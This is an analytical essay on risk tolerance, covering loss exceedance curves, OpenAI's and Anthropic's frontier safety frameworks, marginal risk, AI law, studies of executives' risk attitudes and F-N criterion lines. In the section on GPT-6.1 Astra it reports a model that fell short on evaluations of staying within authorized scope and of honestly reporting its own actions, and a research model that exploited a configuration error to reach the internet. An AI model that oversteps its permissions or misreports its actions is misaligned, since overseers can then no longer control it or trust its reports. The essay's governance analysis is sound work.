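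OpenAI's definition marks a size of loss on the horizontal axis of a loss exceedance graph. The company's risk tolerance curve must have some height at that point, but the definition doesn't specify whether the acceptable probability is one in a million or one in ten. Anthropic's point on the axis is vaguer because the company uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, without the figures that some laws attach to the term.

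OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It considers both when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, which must be within "acceptable levels" with a safety margin. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. In terms of the tolerance test, OpenAI estimates EP(x), the chance of a loss of at least x, but doesn't publish T(x), the chance of such a loss that it would accept.

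A capability threshold doesn't give the yearly probability of a loss, which also depends on the developer's safeguards. Suppose two developers have models at the same threshold, and 1,000 people a year try to use each model for an attack. One developer's safeguards stop 99% of them and the other's stop 99.9%. If one in every 1,000 people who get through kills more than 50 people, the yearly chance of such an attack is about 1% with the first model and 0.1% with the second.

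With a stated tolerance, the developers could work backward to the safeguards they need. If they would accept at most a 0.2% yearly chance of a massacre, their safeguards would have to stop at least 99.8% of the attempts. Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to work this way. Each capability threshold would have a matching safeguard threshold, and developers would use a risk model to show that meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk within tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, the developer that settled for stopping 99% of attempts still accepted a 1% yearly chance of a massacre, perhaps without calculating it.

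Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation well, especially the one in 1,000 figure. But a developer that can't estimate them can't tell whether 99% is enough.

### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

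Both reasons concern how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave, not a new ability. It failed against the standard that Jain described, which was the previous model. This rule is sensible because it keeps each release from being worse than the last and needs no estimate of rare disasters. But it doesn't establish that the predecessor was safe enough. It is also a poor guide to total risk, because a model that deceives people at the same rate per task as its predecessor but does ten times as many tasks will deceive them ten times as often.

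Under the OpenAI framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for a decision that seems to have been its own, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. British ministers, not the plant operators, judged the risk at Canvey Island just tolerable.

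OpenAI described its current process on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models because they needed more time to meet its standards. It accepts that asking for stronger evidence slows releases.

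The process also covers failures during research. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Now a model that reaches the internet triggers an automatic pause, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. As EconoTimes describes them, these rules depend on evidence and incidents. OpenAI moves a model forward when it passes the review, not when the estimated chance of a disaster falls below a stated figure.

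### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic previously made a stronger commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It never put a probability on "acceptable", but the promise did not depend on what anyone else did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

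Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that promise on February 24. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing their models will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

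Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed above all for flexibility. This is a serious objection, because outsiders can hardly plan around a commitment that holds only while it is convenient. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the original promise.

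For models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it is clearly in the lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In a close race where some competitors lack strong safety measures, which is the case for which it rewrote the policy, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

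Instead of setting an acceptable level of risk, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is closer to the decision analysts' approach than to a tolerance curve. It has the same weakness, since the people who estimate the benefit work for the company that wants to proceed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, make the final decision. External review is required only when a report covers models past the research threshold and its public version omits important information, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request a review at any time.

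None of the many numbers in the policy is a probability of catastrophe. The policy requires that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, gives external reviewers 30 days to comment, and states that doubling the pace of progress would turn a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one.

### Marginal risk

Anthropic's report can rely partly on marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what other companies' models already pose. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's second tier for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, while a baseline of competitors' current models changes whenever a competitor releases a new one.

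Suppose five developers offer similar models, and together they create a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe. If any one withdrew, most of its users would switch to the other four, and the chance would fall only to 1.9%. Each company therefore has a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. Those five shares add up to 0.5 points, so the other 1.5 points don't appear in any company's calculation. All five companies would meet a limit of 0.2 points on marginal risk, and the total chance would still be 2%.

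Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company drops a safeguard, the others can drop it too without becoming riskier than the competition.

Anthropic has rules against the worst uses of the marginal risk argument. Its reports must also describe the absolute risk, even when it is significant, and explain what the company did to encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the two executives.

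Whether marginal risk is the right measure depends on who is deciding. For a single company that can't influence the others, it fairly describes what would change if that company withdrew. A government can act on all five companies at once, so it should look at the 2%. Anthropic seems to agree, since it thinks outside bodies that govern every relevant developer would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

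The practice also departs from older safety standards. Ziosi and colleagues cite an international guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, regardless of what competitors do. They conclude that new safety practices in frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it. Under established risk management, an organization decides how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyzes any particular risk. A developer that judges acceptability in each report, in light of the latest competition, reverses this order.

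### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To score well on risk tolerance, a company had to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and translate that into measurable thresholds.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's February policy revision, which removed the promise to keep risks acceptable.

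A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its peers would score 54% overall, with 75% on governance but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, the area that includes tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance from other industries, while analyzing AI risk may need methods that are still unfinished. That partly supports the developers, but it doesn't explain why none of them has published even a provisional figure that would count as a clear tolerance, as HSE did with its 1 in 5,000.

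The scores measure whether a company has put a commitment in writing, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Siméon Campos, one of the six researchers, also led the writing of the proposal from which they took their criteria, so the companies were graded partly on how closely they followed SaferAI's own view of good practice.

Their argument for stating a tolerance doesn't depend on the scoring, though. An explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company relaxes its standards. Anthropic's revision was easy to notice because the company removed a sentence and explained why. If it had kept the phrase "acceptable levels" and accepted more risk without saying so, outsiders could not have known.

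### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet both requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

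Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and explains how it decided. The EU does set a maximum probability of ruin for insurers. The difference is understandable, because insurers can estimate that probability from long records of claims, but it means that AI companies set the tolerance for risks they profit from.

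New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' own frameworks, according to GovAI. So when Anthropic weakened its policy in February, it changed a type of document that legislators had used as a model.

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that OpenAI's framework uses to define severe harm. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. If a company promised to keep the yearly chance of 50 deaths below 1 in 10,000, a court could ask for its estimate and compare the two numbers. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risks at "acceptable levels".

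## Whether executives have a stable tolerance to report

Stelling and colleagues want AI developers to state the most risk they would accept, much as consultants ask executives to state the most financial risk they would accept. Both requests assume that leaders have a tolerance before anyone asks about it. If they do, the same person should give roughly the same answer however the analyst asks the question. Otherwise, the analyst's choice of question partly determines the curve.

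The example firm's chief executive rejected a 1% yearly chance of insolvency only after she heard that it meant nearly one chance in ten over ten years. The two descriptions are equivalent, so a settled tolerance would have produced the same answer to both. It would be just as worrying if an executive gave different limits when the same loss was described as $40 million and as a fifth of the firm's equity, or gave a different curve when asked about the largest loss first instead of the smallest. An executive might also accept both an 8% chance of losing $4 million and an 8% chance of losing $40 million, which would suggest she was judging whether 8% sounded high and ignoring the size of the loss.

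An executive's stated limit can change without showing that her tolerance is unstable. For example, she may lower it after learning that a $40 million loss would break the terms of the bank loan. Two executives who disagree may also each have a stable tolerance, in which case the firm only has to decide whose to use.

### The same venture in two formats

Wehrung (1989), in *Risk Taking over Gains and Losses*, studied 113 senior executives, all men, from oil companies based in Houston and Calgary. Each imagined that his company had put $60 million into a joint drilling venture. In six versions, the venture had a 25% chance of one result and a 75% chance of another, and the possible results were a $60 million gain, a $60 million loss or breaking even. For each version, the executive named the lowest price at which his company should sell its share. For the seventh question, he gave the lowest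 probability of a $60 million gain at which he would risk a $60 million loss rather than break even for certain.

Probabilities and prices both show how willing an executive is to take risks, so the two kinds of answer should agree, but they mostly didn't. Wehrung compared 104 executives' probabilities with the prices they set for a venture that had a 75% chance of losing $60 million and a 25% chance of gaining $60 million. Of these, 71 were bolder when they named a price, 19 were bolder when they named a probability, and 14 were equally bold in both. The split was closer when the gain was more likely than the loss, with 46 bolder on price, 35 bolder on probability, and 22 equally bold in both.

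In the tolerance interview, executives give probabilities. The insurer Resilience asks what a company would pay each year to reduce its chance of a loss, which is closer to asking for a price. If Wehrung's result carries over, the interview would give a stricter curve than Resilience's question at the same firm, and neither curve would obviously be the true one.

The executives' answers about different losses were also only loosely related. Two questions involved a possible $60 million loss with no possible gain, and differed only in whether the chance of the loss was 25% or 75%. The correlation between the two answers was 0.31, so one explained only about 10% of the variation in the other. The executives' attitudes to gains did not predict their attitudes to losses. None of those whose answers Wehrung could classify was cautious about both, whereas an exponential utility function with a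 single R describes a firm that is cautious about both.

Wehrung's findings partly support the interview. Slightly more than half of the executives (59) gave seven answers that were fully consistent with expected utility theory. The share rises to 74% if each executive may change one answer by up to 10% of its possible range. An error of that size is small for a question about even odds, but for a probability it is ten percentage points, which is 20 times the 0.5% limit that the example firm's executives set for insolvency.

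### How much the probability matters to managers

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of managers and concluded that they are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. Managers' decisions depend instead on whether their attention is on a critical performance target. Managers also distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they see as part of the job. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published Shapira's later book on the subject, describes executives who construct scenarios instead of estimating probabilities.

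Chicago Booth's *The Business of Managing Decisions* suggests a reason executives may not have a stable tolerance to report. People picture a car crash just as vividly whether its chance is one in 100 or one in 100,000, and they react to the picture. An executive picturing her firm's insolvency may have the same trouble telling a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance, even though the difference could cost the firm millions in safeguards.

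Managers seem to notice when a loss could ruin the company. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, had a computer offer 224 managers from North America and Europe a series of choices between losses. The first was between losing $10 for certain and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. The program then adjusted the options until the manager had no preference. Some managers decided as if the money were their own, while others decided for their companies, with stakes 1,000 or 100,000 times as large. On average, 71% of the managers preferred to gamble.

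The 75 managers with the largest stakes also considered a possible loss of $20 million, which they were to treat as likely to cause severe cash problems and perhaps bankruptcy. Of these, 59 became more cautious than they had been about smaller losses, and the number who avoided the gamble rose from 34 to 48.

Laughhunn and colleagues' data are less clear than their conclusion that the size of a loss hardly matters until it threatens ruin. About 45% of the managers with the largest stakes were cautious even before the possibility of ruin was introduced, compared with 21% of the others. But the managers with the largest stakes were German and Dutch, so the difference may come from their nationality rather than the size of the stakes.

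Individual managers were also less steady than they first appeared. When the program changed the stakes by a factor of two to ten, 74% of managers stayed bold or stayed cautious. But most answers were bold, and about 60% of managers would have been consistent by chance if each answer had been an independent draw from their group's answers.

This suggests that executives have a clearer idea of which losses matter than of how often they would accept one. The example firm's executives could take the $200 million from its balance sheet, but their 0.5% was a compromise. An analyst who repeats the interview should expect the loss amounts to change less than the probabilities.

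### Real losses, but small ones

Most of these studies used imaginary money. List and Mason (2009), in *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, wanted participants to feel real losses. They recruited 101 students and 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills. Each chief executive first earned at least $100 in other experiments, and each student at least $10. Participants then chose one gamble from each of 40 pairs. The chief executives could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and the students a tenth as much. The chance of the worst loss was between 1% and 20%. The experimenters then drew one pair at random, and participants played the gamble they had chosen from it.

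Under expected utility theory, cutting the chance of the worst loss by a given amount improves a gamble equally whatever the starting chance. Both groups' choices departed from this pattern. List and Mason estimated what a typical participant would pay for a lower risk. Cutting the chance of the $80 loss from 10% to 5%, and raising the chance of the $30 loss to match, saves $2.50 on average, and the participant would pay $1.70 for it. Cutting it from 5% to 2.5% in the same way saves only $1.25, but the participant would pay $1.35.

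List and Mason conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis greatly understates what people would pay to reduce the risk of rare, large losses. Only the second of these estimates supports their conclusion, by a margin of just 10 cents.

The experiment is a bigger problem for decision analysts than for people who draw tolerance curves. Someone with a firm limit of 5% would care a great deal about a cut from 6% to 5% and much less about a cut from 4% to 3%. This preference violates expected utility theory, but it follows from having a limit. The experiment can't show whether the chief executives had such limits, or whether they would have made the same choices a month later.

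### Different tolerances inside one firm

Spetzler's 36 executives worked for the same company but disagreed widely about the same investments. Swalm had found a similar spread among managers in 1966, two years earlier. Walls summarizes Swalm's explanation in *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*. Managers readily admitted making the choices that were best for their own careers, and their caution seemed to fit the sums they were used to handling as individuals rather than their companies' finances.

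Walls surveyed staff at BP Exploration, part of British Petroleum, which was spending about $300 million a year on exploration. The 36 respondents saw ten imaginary drilling prospects, all profitable on average, and chose how large a share of each the company should buy. Their answers imply values of R from about $2.4 million to $8.3 million. Geoscientists (average equivalent to $3.3 million) were more cautious than engineers ($4.6 million), and junior staff were more cautious than managers.

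The rule of thumb that sets R at a quarter of the exploration budget would give $75 million. With that R, the company should have bought a 100% share of nine of the ten prospects. Respondents chose a 100% share in only 11 of 331 answers. Walls warns that junior staff may reject risky projects before they reach senior managers who would have approved them.

Seniority doesn't always make people more willing to take risks. Among the managers with the largest stakes in the experiment by Laughhunn and colleagues, senior managers gave more weight to large losses than junior ones did, especially when ruin was possible. If studies disagree about the direction of the effect, a consultant can't apply a standard correction for seniority.

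Welsh argues in *Personal ruin versus corporate profit* that corporate risk tolerances in the oil and gas industry are the sum of individual tolerances. An employee, who risks personal ruin, can benefit from caution even when the employer would do better to ignore the risk. Welsh suggests comparing the stated tolerance with an ideal one, calculated from the company's chance of ruin given its investments. This is a useful check on the middle of the curve, but someone still has to decide what chance of ruin is acceptable, and executives seem least able to judge that number.

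Officials may have similar personal reasons for caution. In *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers’ Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991) surveyed 23 decision-makers in the Lyon area of France, including most of those responsible for industrial risk there, on how much weight they gave to catastrophic accidents compared with ordinary ones. The decision-makers were strongly averse to catastrophes, and Hubert and colleagues take this as support for rules that give extra weight to accidents with many casualties.

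HSE's review of the literature found little evidence that society as a whole feels this way. Both findings could be right, because an official may have to resign over one accident that kills 100 people but not over 100 accidents that kill one each. A survey of 23 people is also too small to set the slope of an F-N criterion line. From the same base point, a line with a slope of 1.2 permits accidents with 50 or more deaths 23 times as often as a line with a slope of 2.

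### Building the answer during the interview

Defenders of the interview can accept most of this evidence. Gollier and Hilton write that people generally construct their preferences while making a decision, and that cognitive and social influences affect the result. On this view, an executive who has never thought about a 0.5% chance of insolvency does not already have an answer, but a good interview can help her work one out. The analyst shows her where her answers conflict, she corrects them, and the board adopts the result as policy. The main question is then whether the firm keeps to the curve.

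There is some evidence that executives can resolve contradictions in their answers about risk. Wehrung found 44 cases in which an executive's decision to sell or keep a venture contradicted the price he had named for it. Whenever Wehrung pointed out such a contradiction in an interview, the executive willingly changed one of the two answers.

*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a similar correction at Woodward-Clyde, an engineering consultancy that assessed its executives' utility functions to identify and discuss their differences. In 1972, a planning committee had decided that the firm's professionals should have an average of 2.25 degrees, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. The target looked too high once someone worked out that if a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree,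 at least half would need doctorates. The example firm's chief executive likewise recognized what the stated tolerance implied after seeing the ten-year chance of insolvency.

Adoption can also settle disagreements between executives. Smith describes a "subscription model", in which a firm declares its attitude to risk, perhaps in its charter, and people accept it by choosing to work for the firm or buy its shares. Britain's limit for industrial accidents has a similar history. Ministers probably had no preference for one in 5,000 years before they considered Canvey Island, but HSE used the number for decades afterwards.

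However, an analyst has more influence over a preference they help construct than over one they discover. Kimbrough and Weber (1994), in *An Empirical-Comparison of Utility-Assessment Programs*, tested four computer programs that estimate a person's utility function by asking questions. People followed a program's recommendation to some degree even when it went against their intuitive judgment. An executive might defer to a confident consultant in the same way, so her consistent answers could reflect the consultant's views rather than her own.

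A constructed tolerance may also change after a loss. Ruhm and colleagues warn that executives may then give quite different answers, either because the risk now seems larger or because they are less willing to bear it. If the example firm cut its limit at $40 million from 8% to 2% the month after a data theft, the old curve probably never represented a firm policy.

I think the reply succeeds, but it changes what the curve represents. If executives form their tolerance during the interview, the 0.5% is a decision, and they should have to justify it as they would any other decision, with reasons beyond "that is our risk tolerance."

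### How much the studies show about company losses

| Study | Who answered | Largest possible loss | Chance of a loss | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Mason | 29 chief executives | $80 | 1% to 20% for the largest loss | Real |
| Laughhunn and colleagues | 224 managers | $20 million | 50% at first, then varied | Imaginary |
| Wehrung | 113 oil executives | $60 million | 25% or 75% in most questions | Imaginary |
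| Walls | 36 oil company staff | $6 million | 10% to 90% | Imaginary |

The hardest question for the example firm is whether to accept a 0.5% chance of losing $200 million. None of these studies combines real consequences with a loss large enough to matter to a company and a probability that low. The coffee executives said they considered the stakes large, but losing $80 they had just earned is very different from explaining a bankruptcy to a board. List and Mason warn that their setting was highly stylized and possibly far removed from real decisions.

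Answers to hypothetical choices could be misleading, because oil executives might be bolder on a questionnaire than with their company's money, or might think less carefully when nothing depends on the answer. A tolerance interview falls between a hypothetical choice and a real one, since no money changes hands but the answers may become policy.

The studies give good reason to expect that the format of the question will change an executive's answer, and that she will find small probabilities hard to judge. These problems seem unlikely to disappear when the probability falls from 25% to 0.5%, where people have even less experience to draw on. But the studies don't show how large the effects would be in a real tolerance interview, with an analyst there to point out contradictions.

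### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have interviewed the same executives twice about their tolerance curve. Researchers could interview the chief executive and finance chief separately at each of 60 firms. Interviewers would open with a probability of 1% at half of the firms, chosen at random, and 50% at the others. Within each half, interviews would vary in whether they started with the smallest or largest loss and whether they used yearly or ten-year probabilities. Every executive would answer for at least two losses that differ tenfold, such as 2% and 20% of the firm's equity.

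The researchers would then point out contradictions to half of the executives, let them revise their answers, and ask their boards to adopt the result. The other half would get no help. Six months later, a different analyst would interview everyone again, starting from a different number and without showing them the old curve. The researchers would also record any large losses, takeovers or new loans in between, since these are good reasons for a tolerance to change.

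If executives already have a tolerance, their first answers should hardly depend on the opening number. If a structured interview can create one, their first answers would depend on the opening number, but the executives who corrected their contradictions would give nearly the same curve six months later. If neither is true, both groups' answers would move toward the first number the second analyst mentioned.

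The size of the drift matters more than whether it is statistically significant. If a new analyst could easily get the example firm's executives to accept a 1% chance of insolvency instead of 0.5%, the firm would pass or fail the comparison depending on which analyst it hired.

A broker such as WTW, which already tells clients to repeat the exercise, could run a smaller version at little extra cost. It would only need to change the opening number and hide the earlier answers from the executives.

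## Whether passing a tolerance curve is a consistent test

Even if the example firm's executives gave the same curve six months apart in the experiment, its results could still be inconsistent, because they also depend on how the firm compares its risk with the curve. The best-known criticism of this comparison concerns F-N criterion lines, which safety regulators use to judge risks measured in deaths. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk* that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions, and they would rather have regulators minimize expected disutility. Their objections also apply to an executive's curve for monetary losses, because it has the same pass rule.

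### A score that depends on one point

Evans and Verlander turn the pass rule into a score. Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restates it as

v = max F(n)/C(n), taken over every number of deaths n.

Here F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people, and C(n) is the frequency that the line permits. A system passes if v is 1 or less, and it is "just tolerable" if v is exactly 1.

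The example plant's ratios against Hong Kong's upper line are 0.76 at 2 deaths, 0.8 at 10, 1.5 at 50 and 0.4 at 200, so its score is 1.5. If the firm eliminated every loading bay fire and pipe break, the score would still be 1.5.

A regulator could use v to choose between options by picking the one with the lowest score. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, because it minimizes a maximum. It can lead to odd choices. The new loading bay would save 600 lives per million years and leave the score at 1.5. A small change to the chlorine tank that prevented one burst over the industrial estate per million years would save 50 lives and reduce the score to 1.45. A regulator following the minimax rule would choose the small change, even though it saves a twelfth as many lives.

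Systems with the same score can also differ greatly in how many deaths they cause. The line 1/n, for example, permits one accident a year that kills at least one person and one in 1,000 years that kills at least 1,000. A system whose only accident kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years touches this line at one point and causes an average of one death a year. A system that follows the line exactly, from 1 death to 1,000, causes about 7.5 deaths a year. This average is the sum of F(n) over every n, or 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, because an accident that kills five people counts once in each of F(1) to F(5). Both systems have a score of 1. Høj makes the same comparison in *F-N Criterion lines* with a line 100 times stricter, and gets 0.01 deaths a year for the first system and 0.075 for the second.

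If the first system's accident became 10% more frequent, that system would average 1.1 deaths a year and fail, while the system averaging 7.5 deaths a year would still pass.

Few real plants have curves that stay close to a tolerance line along its whole length, so the difference is usually smaller. If every accident at the example plant became a third less frequent, the plant would just pass Hong Kong's line. It would then cause about 1.9 deaths per 1,000 years, roughly twice the minimum for a plant whose curve touches the line.

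Høj also objects to using the slope of the line to express aversion to large accidents. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 implies that an accident with 100 deaths does about 69 billion francs of harm beyond the deaths. With a slope of 3 and 1,000 deaths, the extra harm is 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the yearly output of the world economy. These figures are a good reason to avoid steep slopes, but they are an equally good reason to avoid a disutility function with the same exponent.

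### Joining two systems

Evans and Verlander consider inconsistency the more serious objection. They think that if two systems are both tolerable, both just tolerable or both intolerable, the two together should be judged the same way.

The counterexample uses the line 1/n. One system has accidents that kill 10 people, at a rate of 0.1 a year. The other has accidents that kill 100 people, at a rate of 0.01 a year. Each system's curve touches the line and has a score of 1. A regulator could judge the two systems together against the same line, or against a line twice as high because there are two of them.

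| | Accidents a year with 10 or more deaths | Accidents a year with 100 or more deaths | Line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.1 | 0 | 1/n | 1 |
| Second system | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/n | 1 |
| Both, same line | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1/n | 1.1 |
| Both, doubled line | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2/n | 0.55 |

The pair fails under the same line because it has 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, and the limit is 0.1. This result is weak evidence against lines in particular, because any fixed limit can pass two systems separately and fail them together. For example, each system causes one death a year on average, so a regulator that capped average deaths at one a year would also pass each system and fail the pair.

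The score of 0.55 is harder to defend. Evans and Verlander reason that if society tolerates one line for each system, it should tolerate the sum of the two lines for the pair. A cap on average deaths meets this condition, since the limit doubles to two deaths a year and the pair, which causes exactly two, just passes. Under the doubled line, though, the pair scores 45% below the limit. Two systems that each killed 10 people 0.1 times a year would also cause two deaths a year, but their joint score would be 1. A regulator would have to explain why two deaths a year are more tolerable when they come from accidents of different sizes.

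Two systems that each fail alone can pass together under the doubled line. If both of the original systems had accidents one and a half times as often, each would fail alone with a score of 1.5. Together they would pass, with 0.165 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.015 with 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02.

A pair's joint score can be wrong, but it can't fall below 0.5, because each just-tolerable system reaches half of the doubled line by itself. The minimum is lower with more systems of different sizes. Five systems that kill 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people at a time, each just tolerable alone, would have a joint score of about 0.22 under a line five times as high.

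The example has an equivalent in money. Two subsidiaries of one company each have an independent 5% chance of losing $40 million in a year, and the company allows each a 5% chance of losing that much, so both pass. If the company merges them, the chance of losing at least $40 million is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the merged business fails the same limit.

The merged result is the accurate one for the company's owners, who had a 9.75% chance of losing $40 million before the merger too. But the merged business is larger, so its leaders might reasonably want a looser limit. If they double the permitted probability to 10%, the business barely passes. If they instead double the amount and allow a 5% chance of losing $80 million, it passes easily, because the chance of that loss is only 0.25%. The original tolerance curve doesn't determine which limit is right for a business twice the size.

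Regulators have the same difficulty deciding what counts as one system, as Dutch advisers found with filling stations and chemical complexes. Dam engineers also have to choose a type of chart. Most authorities with explicit risk criteria for dams use F-N charts, but the US Bureau of Reclamation uses f-N charts. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* gives two examples of how the choice affects the evaluation.

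### Passing by splitting up

Splitting a firm can turn a fail into a pass, just as merging can turn a pass into a fail. The example firm has a 1% chance of a $300 million disaster at its plant, but its executives accept only a 0.5% chance of losing $200 million or more. Suppose the firm sets up two subsidiaries, one to pay for any disaster between January and June and the other for any disaster between July and December. If a disaster is equally likely in each half of the year, each subsidiary has a 0.5% chance of losing $300 million. Both pass if the limit stays at 0.5% for losses above $200 million. The parent company keeps only the outage and the data theft, and passes too. If the limit kept falling beyond $200 million, the firm would need five subsidiaries to pass.

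The plant is exactly as dangerous as before, and the group as a whole still has a 1% chance of losing $300 million.

Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, proves that a sophisticated insurer could do this on a much larger scale. The EU limits an insurer's yearly chance of ruin to 0.5%. To meet that limit, the insurer could divide everything that might happen in a year into 200 equally likely sets of outcomes and create 200 companies that each bear the whole loss in one set. No company would have more than a 0.5% chance of losing anything, so none would need capital against the loss, even if the loss were certain to happen. Weber proves more generally that an insurance group with enough companies needs only the capital it would need if the best possible outcome were guaranteed.

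Splitting works only if the regulator adds up the companies' separate requirements. If it also tests the group's consolidated balance sheet, the full loss reappears. Weber doubts that regulators can always enforce a consolidated test, because a group might place some companies outside the European Economic Area. New companies also cost money to set up and run, and *Risk sharing for capital requirements with multidimensional security markets* (2018) shows that splitting eventually stops if these costs keep growing with the number of companies.

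A firm that sets its own limits can avoid the problem by testing its total loss.

Splitting a loss also changes the result under an exponential utility function. With a risk tolerance coefficient, R, of $33 million, the example firm should pay up to $147 million a year to remove the disaster risk. If it divided the loss equally among ten subsidiaries, each with an R of $33 million, they should pay only about $4.8 million in total. The total could never fall below the average loss of $3 million, however many subsidiaries there were. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) reports more generally that the saving from splitting is limited under the exponential rule and unlimited under the 0.5% type of rule.

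### The same test in mathematical finance

Mathematicians who study the regulation of banks and insurers have worked on tolerance curves under other names. They start from Value-at-Risk, the loss a firm has only a small, fixed chance of exceeding (0.5% a year in the EU rule for insurers).

Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2018), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, replace the fixed chance with a function that permits larger losses only with smaller probabilities. In other words, they replace it with a risk tolerance curve. In the notation of loss exceedance curves, their measure is

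ΛVaR = the smallest m such that EP(x) ≤ T(x) for every loss x above m.

Someone could find it by moving left from the far right of the graph until the firm's curve rises above its limit. For the example firm, this happens at $300 million, the cost of the plant disaster.

The number is hard to act on, because the firm doesn't need $300 million to pass. Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*, instead calculate the smallest amount of cash that would bring the firm within its curve if it set the money aside to absorb losses. Their formula for this amount, which they call Loss VaR, is

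LVaR = max [VaR(u) − u], taken over every loss u from zero up.

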